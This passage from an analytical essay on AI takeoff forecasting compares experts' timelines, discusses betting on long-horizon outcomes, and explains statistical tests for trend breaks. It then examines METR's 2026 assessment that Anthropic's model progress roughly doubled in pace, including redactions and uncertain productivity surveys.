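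Christiano has since changed his mind about speed for other reasons. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), published on 16 November, he put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if nobody slows down. In remarks quoted in Zvi's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026), he named two recent causes: AI's results in mathematics and computer science research, and the reports from METR and Anthropic on the pace of progress there. He also said that the most obvious error in his past predictions was expecting slower progress.

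If superintelligence arrived by the end of 2027 and the economy then doubled within a year, takeoff would be fast by Christiano's own criterion, because there would have been no time for a four-year doubling first. Yudkowsky could reasonably claim to have been right about that. But Christiano also predicted that coding assistants would go from poor to slightly less poor and greatly speed up programming before superintelligence arrived, and that prediction has held up well. His criterion depends on both how soon and how abruptly superintelligence arrives, and each man could well be right about one of these.

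### The disagreement of November 2026

Two weeks after the subject of that interview gave his warning in public lectures, Erdil and Kokotajlo discussed the same question with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports that Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that yields AIs more competent than any human expert, though he said 10–20% in the conversation itself. Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. Both now expect automation sooner than they did before. Metacast's *AGI is Still 30 Years Away* (2025) gives Erdil's timelines in April 2025 as 2045 or later, and his median for full automation is now 2040. When Rodriguez and Cox interviewed Kokotajlo earlier in 2026, his median for the full automation of AI research was the end of 2028. By November he considered it slightly more likely than not in 2027.

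Patel's view had changed the most, since earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. On 13 November he wrote that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030. His main argument is from mathematics, where models went from adding four-digit numbers unreliably in 2023 to solving a Millennium Prize Problem three years later. Ord had objected that there is very little evidence of AI asking powerful questions or opening new fields. Patel replied that AI research needs this less than mathematics does, because mathematicians want understanding while AI companies want whatever makes training work better. Working through a long list of well-defined ideas is therefore worth far more to AI companies, he argued.

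That is a reasonable argument about which skills matter, but it doesn't account for the resources needed to check results. A computer can verify a formal proof with little computation, whereas testing an idea for training a large model may require an expensive experiment. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) addresses a reader who uses AI at work every day and sees nothing like the predicted gains. Patel partly agrees, having argued for a year and a half that the models' inability to learn on the job makes them less productive.

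Erdil said his disagreement with Kokotajlo was about the "software-only singularity", in which the feedback loop improves AI software by many orders of magnitude without more chips, giving perhaps ten years of progress in six months. This helps in choosing an indicator, and the obvious candidate is whether AI fully automates research at a leading company in 2027. The numbers below are invented, except for Kokotajlo's roughly 55% for automation, but they add up to about the totals the two men gave.

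| | Kokotajlo | Erdil |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of full automation of AI research in 2027 | 55% | 20% |
| Explosion before 2029, if so | 80% | 50% |
| Explosion before 2029, if not | 30% | 12% |
| Explosion before 2029, overall | 57.5% | 19.6% |

The 38-point gap between the two sides would shrink to 30 points if automation came in 2027 and to 18 if it didn't. Most of the disagreement would remain after automation because the two sides would still disagree about what it would lead to.

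A better question would be how fast software improves once AIs do most of the work. Tadepalli estimates that software has recently become about 2.5 times as efficient each year. At three times that pace, it would become about 16 times as efficient a year. Evaluators could test this by recording how much computing power it takes to train a model to a fixed level of ability, which largely separates the effect of better software from that of more chips. Given their stated views, the two sides should react to the results of 2027 roughly as follows.

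| Result by the end of 2027 | Kokotajlo | Erdil |
|---|---|---|
| AIs do most of the research at a leading company, and its software improves at three or more times the old pace | Expected | Very surprising |
| AIs do most of the research, but software improves no faster than in 2026 | Very surprising | Expected |
| People still choose and direct most research projects | Somewhat surprising | Expected |
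| AI still can't beat many ordinary video games, and robots fold laundry far more slowly than people | Very surprising | Surprising |

The last row comes from Erdil's predictions for 2027 that AI would beat any game on the Steam store and control robots in simple physical tasks at about human speed. Success at both would barely separate his view from Kokotajlo's, since Kokotajlo expects superintelligence that year.

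Patel's forecast is the least likely to be refuted in 2027, because it allows until 2030. Christiano's is only slightly more likely to be. If a year passes at full speed without superintelligence, that result favours someone who had given it 5% over Christiano, who gave it about 33%, by a ratio of 0.95/0.67, or 1.4. Even the question that Erdil and Kokotajlo debated would not strongly favour either of them. With Kokotajlo at 55% and Erdil at 20%, an explosion before 2029 would favour Kokotajlo by a ratio of 2.75, and its absence would favour Erdil by 1.8. They agreed that the difference between their probabilities was not huge, and that either was high enough to call for a serious plan.

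### Collecting on a long bet

Betting gives forecasters an incentive to be careful, but it works badly over long periods. When Manifold, a platform for betting with play money, opened its market on the Olympiad question in early 2022, one trader pushed the price from 58% down to 40%, then remarked that the stake would be locked up for years. A share that costs 40 cents and is worth 50 offers an expected gain of 25%, but that is only about 6% a year over almost four years. Traders with better uses for their money will not correct the price. Manifold's staff considered offering small interest-free loans against such bets, and side markets on what the price would be a few months later.

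The winner of a bet on takeoff may also be unable to collect, or may not care about the money. If AI has killed everyone, nobody is left to pay or be paid. If it has made everyone rich, a thousand dollars hardly matters, and if it has disrupted the legal and financial system, the loser may not pay. Christiano ran into this problem when he offered Yudkowsky a bet on fast growth. He suggested paying out once the end of the world looked close, under conditions he called somewhat arbitrary, because Yudkowsky could otherwise hardly win before 2045 "unless the world ends".

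One solution is for the person who doubts takeoff to pay first. Erdil could give Kokotajlo $100 today, and Kokotajlo would return a larger sum at the start of 2029 if there had been no explosion. Ignoring interest, Erdil should accept any repayment above $125, since he expects to receive it 80% of the time. Kokotajlo, who gives an explosion a 55% chance, expects to repay 45% of the time, so he should accept any repayment below $222. Both should therefore accept $170. But Erdil would have to trust Kokotajlo to still have the money, and the repayment they agreed on would also depend on how much each of them values money now compared with money in 2029.

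Bets on earlier events avoid most of these problems, provided they resolve while courts and currencies still function. A bet on how efficient AI software has become by the end of 2027 would pay out normally in most of the futures that either man considers likely, though Kokotajlo might be too busy to collect.

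## How could we tell that a regime change has begun, and has it?

AI progress on tasks with checkable answers sped up around 2024, and at Anthropic it has probably sped up again since October 2025. A new way of training models is enough to explain the first speedup. AI's help with research probably caused much of the second, but the public evidence doesn't yet show whether the pace will keep rising, as a takeoff requires.

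### Tests for a break in a trend

The easiest case is a suspected break at a known date, such as the release of a new kind of model. An analyst fits one straight line to all the results, then fits separate lines to the results before and after the date. Two lines always fit at least as well as one, because they have four adjustable numbers (two levels and two slopes) instead of two. The Chow test, which the economist Gregory Chow published in 1960, checks whether the improvement is larger than chance would usually produce:

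F = [(S₁ − S₂)/2] / [S₂/(*n* − 4)]

Here S₁ is the sum of squared errors around one line, S₂ is the sum around two lines, and *n* is the number of results. Suppose using two lines halves the sum from 240 to 120. With 20 results, F is 8, which is strong evidence of a break because without one F would exceed 3.6 only 5% of the time. With eight results, the same improvement gives an F of only 2, which is weak evidence because the 5% threshold is then 6.9.

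Analysts usually don't know the date of a change in advance, so they calculate F for every possible date and keep the largest value. This search makes false alarms more likely. Ten independent tests, each with a 5% false alarm rate, have a 40% chance of producing at least one false alarm. Neighbouring dates share most of their data, so the real figure is lower, but it is still well above 5%. The largest F therefore has to pass a higher threshold than the F for a single date chosen in advance. The higher threshold also applies when an analyst notices a bend in a graph and tests only that date, because they have already searched the dates by eye.

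Another method, expanding-window cross-validation, tests curves on data that was not used to fit them, as Farmer and Lafond did for technology costs. The analyst fits several curves to the early results, measures how far each curve misses the later results, then adds one more result to the early set and repeats. This method penalises needlessly complicated curves and can compare curves of any shape. But it needs results from after the break, so it can confirm a change only some time later.

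### How soon a change of pace would show

Suppose an index has been growing by 15 points a year, as the Epoch Capabilities Index has, and each new result has a typical error of 3 points. A result stands out once it is 6 points, or two typical errors, above the old trend. If the pace doubles, the gap between new results and the old trend grows by 15 points a year and reaches 6 points in 0.4 years. If the pace rises by only 20%, the gap grows by 3 points a year and takes two years to reach 6 points.

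| New pace, as a multiple of the old | Extra points per year | Months until the gap is 6 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 3 | 24 |
| 1.3 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 7.5 | 9.6 |
| 2 | 15 | 4.8 |
| 3 | 30 | 2.4 |

These times are optimistic because they assume the analyst knows the old slope exactly. Frequent checking also causes false alarms. Someone who checked one new result a month for two years would have about a 40% chance of seeing at least one 6-point gap even if nothing had changed. Requiring a 9-point gap would cut that chance to about 3%, but a doubling would then take seven months to stand out.

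A one-off jump of 6 points would trigger the same alarm immediately. To distinguish it from a steeper trend, the analyst has to measure the slope of the later results alone. If there were only two, they would need to be about seven months apart for a pace of 30 points a year to differ clearly from 15.

A doubling of the pace in October 2025 should therefore have been visible by late 2026. A small acceleration that began that month could still be hidden in the noise.

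### The acceleration that came with reasoning models

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) applied the third method to four measures of AI ability: the Epoch Capabilities Index, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index of mathematics tests, and an index from WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine learning problems. It compared eight curves on each measure, which ranged from the slowest, a single straight line, to the fastest, a hyperbola that becomes infinite at a finite date. The other six were a line with a possible break at an unknown date, four curves that bend upwards, and a pair of separate lines, one for non-reasoning models and one for reasoning models, which generate a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer.

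The researchers fitted each curve to at least the first four or five results and tested how well it predicted the later ones. Before comparing the curves, they chose the error on results up to six months ahead as their main measure. They also prepared the data in four ways, because companies now release models more often, and frequent releases can look like faster progress. In one version, they drew a line between successive record scores so that the number of releases didn't matter. They then removed individual results, or blocks of a tenth of the data, to see whether a different curve would rank first.

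On three of the four measures, progress clearly sped up rather than following a single straight line. Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best predictions overall on those three, with reasoning models starting from a higher level and improving two to three times as fast. But several upward-bending curves also predicted well on individual measures. The study is therefore good evidence that the pace changed, but it can't show whether the new pace is constant or still rising.

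WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration. The test gives models only five attempts to submit working code and doesn't let them use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent training has not focused on such conditions. The test also had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so the study could easily have missed a break in the trend.

The change on the other three measures is a regime change by the definition used here, because the old trend no longer predicts the new data. It need not involve recursive self-improvement. Around the time reasoning models appeared, companies also began to use more computing power for each answer and to rely more on reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for correct results. Human researchers could have made all these changes without much help from AI.

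If AI's help with research causes the acceleration, the pace should rise again as the AIs improve, but if a new training method causes it, the faster pace should last only until the method has been fully exploited. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on METR's data from early 2026, expects progress to slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of computing budgets. A company that uses 1% of its training compute for reinforcement learning can increase that amount a hundredfold without buying more chips. After that, the amount can grow only as fast as the company's total training compute.

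A total can also accelerate when none of its parts does. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at a rate of eightfold a year in early 2026. But throughout this period OpenAI grew three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so Anthropic's share of the total rose. Suppose one company starts with revenue of 10 and grows 3.5-fold each year, while another starts with 1 and grows tenfold. Their total grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third.

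### METR's time-horizon trend

METR measures a model's time horizon by giving it many tasks and fitting a curve that relates its success rate to how long each task takes a person. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines the 50% horizon as the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. For example, a model that succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks has a 50% horizon of four hours, which is two doublings from one hour and two more from 16.

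The original trend was a doubling every seven months, or about 3.3-fold growth a year. METR noted at the time that progress might have sped up in 2024, but only six results supported this. After METR revised its set of tasks in January 2026, *METR Time Horizons* put recent growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every three and a half months.

METR's January 2026 revision increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228, and the number that take a person at least eight hours from 14 to 31. But METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the length of the rest. For Anthropic's Opus 4.5, the upper end of the uncertainty range fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times, so the model's true time horizon could still be more than double the estimate. METR also found that the trend depends somewhat on which tasks are included, so part of the apparent acceleration could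 come from changing the tasks. Epoch AI's study used the revised time horizons, but it also found acceleration on the Epoch Capabilities Index and the mathematics index, so the change of tasks is unlikely to explain all of the acceleration.

In November, METR published a further update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially on a task set that now included much longer and more open-ended tasks. The models did worse on tasks that require judgment. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI ability, its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people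 at scoring philosophical arguments.

Automatic checks can overstate success even in coding. METR's *Notes* describe a study of recent AI agents' solutions to SWE-bench Verified problems. The software's maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the solutions that passed the automatic tests. This lowers the estimate of how useful the agents are, but it doesn't refute an acceleration, since a constant overstatement would leave the rate of improvement unchanged.

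### What METR found at Anthropic

Outsiders see only the models a company releases, so METR sent the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff to Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They held about 15 interviews and examined staff numbers, surveys, training compute, measures of algorithmic efficiency and benchmark scores for unreleased models.

They measured the pace of progress with AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The different estimates compare the recent pace with an earlier one:

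| Estimate | Recent pace divided by earlier pace |
|---|---|
| AECI since October 2025 | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same, with other reasonable choices in the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| Anthropic's document on its Haiku 5.5 model | 1.7 |
| METR's overall judgment of progress on well-specified tasks | About 2 (1.3 or 3 would not be surprising) |

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) also gives results for other analytical choices and for all developers. The results for other analytical choices deserve as much attention as the 95% interval, because the interval accounts for errors in the scores but assumes that METR set up the analysis correctly. Under one of the alternatives, there is almost no acceleration. The interval is also somewhat too narrow if METR chose October 2025 because the scores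 seemed to start rising faster then.

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that the figure of 1.9 is higher than the one in the Haiku 5.5 document because METR included newer, unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three such models that finished training between July and October. Someone who relied only on released models would therefore have seen the acceleration later and thought it was smaller.

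METR was confident that training compute had not caused the change, because compute had not started growing faster. Better methods, more researchers and more productive researchers remain possible causes. METR's guess of about 80% for AI's contribution applies only to the present acceleration, since METR thought that other causes had played a large part in late 2025. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) adds that METR had no decisive evidence on AI's role, and that Anthropic's staff disagreed about it.

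If the contributions multiply, an 80% share of a doubling means that AI sped up progress by a factor of 2^0.8, or about 1.7, and everything else sped it up by a factor of 1.15. This matches the 1.7 that Lifland and his colleagues used in their November forecasts. Both numbers depend on METR's guess about the share. If AI caused only half of the doubling, it would have sped up progress by a factor of about 1.4.

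METR found no sign of a bottleneck in algorithms, data or computing power that would stop progress in the next 12 months. It was not confident in this conclusion because it had changed its mind about the possible bottlenecks several times as it received more detailed information. Staff described AI mainly as an assistant. AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training a model on its own, though some researchers saw early signs that this might change soon.

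### Evidence that outsiders cannot check

Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence in METR's full report of about 100 pages, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of the bottlenecks and forecasts. METR wrote that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. So readers might disagree about the size of the acceleration even if they had the complete report.

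In KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would help others go faster. His argument is serious, but the redactions mean the public has to rely on METR's judgment for one of the most important measurements in AI forecasting.

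METR took no payment from Anthropic, although it accepted free use of the models and acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR had also planned to check how Anthropic divides its computing power between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic withdrew that check midway.

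METR initially expected little acceleration, which makes bias towards a high estimate less likely. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German translation of the report's opening, gives METR's reasons. Research gets harder as it advances, and progress depends heavily on growth in computing power, so a large speed-up without faster growth in training compute would need a remarkable increase in something else. Most of the project's staff still concluded that a speed-up of about this size had probably happened.

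### How much does AI speed up the work?

Staff reports suggest a far larger effect than METR's estimate of overall progress. In informal Slack polls in October, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. A few months earlier, when using Mythos 5, they had reported about half that. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because people answered with little thought, and because faster individuals don't necessarily make the whole company faster. If AI made half of the work on a project 12 times as fast and didn't affect the rest, the project would go about 1.8 times as fast.

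Earlier surveys had similar problems. In May 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. The sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and the wording could have influenced the replies. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as negative. METR accepted the report's conclusion that the risk was very low, but based on other evidence. It criticised the report for overlooking the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

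METR ran a controlled trial with software developers, which should be more reliable than a survey, but the trial ran into problems as the tools improved. According to METR's February 2026 update, some developers refused to work without AI, METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and it could not reliably measure working time for developers who ran several agents at once. METR thought AI was helping more than in early 2025, but considered its data very weak evidence of how much more.

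Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, instead tried to infer the uplift from the amount of code. Anthropic had reported that each contributor merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa argued that this implies coding agents alone have more than doubled research output, if the code is as good and as concise as before.

The argument depends on how far extra code can replace other research work. If people originally spent half their time coding and each project still needed the same mix of code and other work, even instant coding would only double the number of projects, and therefore the amount of code. An eightfold increase in code therefore suggests that people are using extra code in place of something else, such as careful planning. In one standard economic model that allows this, research output rises by a factor of 8 to the power of coding's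 original share of the work. That factor is about 2.8 if the share was one half, and 2 if it was one third.

Other METR researchers disagreed with Kwa. One commenter on Kwa's argument said that their company now tests more product ideas in code but finds good ones about as often as before. If much of the extra code at Anthropic also tests ideas without finding good ones more often, the uplift in research could be well below 2.

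OpenAI's *Research acceleration* includes a more concrete measure, how often agents complete research tasks on their own. Between March and October 2026, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The rate depended strongly on the kind of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models. OpenAI concluded that people were still central to its research.

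OpenAI also asked researchers what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's staff. If a team of six with agents produces as much as a team of ten without them, the agents multiply the team's output by about 1.7. A 12-fold uplift would justify giving up more than 90% of the staff. The comparison is rough, because the question was hypothetical and the two figures come from different companies, but it suggests that people give much lower figures when they have to consider what they would trade for the tools.

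### Anthropic's measures and its threshold

Anthropic reports that the share of its research led by Claude rose from less than 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August, based on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Zvi quotes Todd's extrapolation that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and will have automated almost all of it by the end of that year.

The result depends on the choice of curve. A straight line from 1% in February to 26% in August reaches 50% in early 2027 and 100% in early 2028. An S-shaped logistic curve through the same two points passes 50% in October 2026, when staff were telling METR that AI was mainly an assistant. Two data points are too few to determine the shape of the curve. The ratings of who "led" a piece of work also come from a model, so they could change when Anthropic replaces that model.

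Anthropic's safety policy also has a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up progress. According to Benzinga (2026), Anthropic judged in its August risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. It was less confident of this than before because its most concrete tests no longer captured improvements. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low. But METR thought that those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold and that the public report understated the acceleration. Cotra, who now works at METR, concluded from the November assessment that Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

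On 10 November, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It said it had relied on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on observations of current ones. The threshold covers an expected acceleration as well as an observed one, so the statement is partly a forecast. It shows what the company believes and is prepared to tell investors, but it shouldn't count as a second measurement of the speed-up that METR found.

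### What people had expected

An acceleration of this size surprised most forecasters. According to Zvi, METR's team had not expected a substantial one, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. A speed-up that small would have taken 16 to 32 months to detect at the error assumed in the example above. Kwa's simplified version of the AI Futures Project's model, published in February, predicted 99% automation of AI research in about 2032.

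Anthropic's published estimates had been rising. About six weeks before METR's report, a document on Opus 5.5 gave a speed-up of at least 1.5. Zvi argued that anyone who changed their mind a lot in November had made a mistake earlier, because the companies had been saying much the same for months.

A surprising measurement is also more likely to be wrong than an expected one. Suppose a forecaster gave a 4% probability to a true speed-up of at least 1.7, slightly more than the AI Futures Project's most aggressive August forecast did. Suppose the forecaster also thinks an assessment like METR's would report such a speed-up 80% of the time if it were real, and 5% of the time if it weren't. After the report, the forecaster should raise the probability to 40%, or to only 14% if false reports happened 20% of the time. Forecasters who now treat the speed-up as established must think that METR very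 rarely makes such errors, or that their own earlier probability was far too low. The second is plausible, because they had not seen the unreleased models.

### Four readings and what each predicts

Adding the newest internal models raised the estimated pace from 1.7 to 1.9, a small rise compared with the uncertainty. This counts against the view that Anthropic made a one-off jump and the pace was otherwise unchanged, because later models on the old slope should eventually have lowered the estimate. Zvi wrote that one could argue for that view, with Mythos Preview as the jump, when considering only released models.

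The acceleration may also look large because Anthropic's earlier progress was unusually slow. The figure of 1.4 for all developers supports this. METR suggested that the gap between 1.4 and 1.9 may exist because the estimate of Anthropic's earlier progress is too low, or because other companies tune their models more closely to the tests. If the estimate is too low, Anthropic's true speed-up was smaller than 1.9.

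A third possibility is that the speed-up is real but mostly limited to tasks whose answers a computer can check. Reinforcement learning works best on these tasks, and they make up most of AECI and of the measures on which Epoch AI found acceleration. METR's tests of judgment support this reading, and so do the much shorter task lengths that Naam reported for real work inside OpenAI and Google. But much of AI research is writing code and running experiments with measurable results, so faster progress on checkable tasks could still speed it up, even if AI remained poor at choosing research directions.

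The last reading is that this is the start of a feedback loop. METR's estimate of AI's share and the lack of visible bottlenecks favor this view. But a fixed amount of AI help could also double the pace once, and that gain would fade as ideas got harder to find. A takeoff requires AI help to keep growing fast enough to overcome this increasing difficulty.

The four readings predict different results for 2027. In the table, the index grew by 15 points per year before October 2025 and by 28 points in the year after.

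| Reading | Growth of the index in the next year | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| One-off jump | Back to about 15 points | New models stay above the old line by a constant amount |
| Slow baseline | Close to the pace of other leading companies | Their models show little further acceleration |
| Easily checked tasks | 28 points or more, until the tests reach their ceiling | Much slower gains in judgment and real projects |
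| Feedback loop | Well above 28 points, and rising | AI does more of the research, and companies with better internal models speed up more |

More than one reading could be true at once. Anthropic might have had a slow baseline and also be at the start of a feedback loop. The pace would then rise again, but from a true speed-up below 1.9.

With a typical error of 3 points, it would take about five and a half months to detect a return to the old pace in October 2026, so it should be clear by spring 2027 whether there was only a jump. A further 50% rise in the pace would take about five months to detect, and a further 20% rise would take just over a year, so a weak feedback loop could remain undetected until late 2027.

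These dates depend on tests where the best models can still score higher, and on companies letting evaluators see unreleased models. A deliberate slowdown could also produce the same drop in growth as the end of a one-off jump. To tell the two apart, evaluators would need to record how long a company held a model back and how fast it improved the model before and after the delay.
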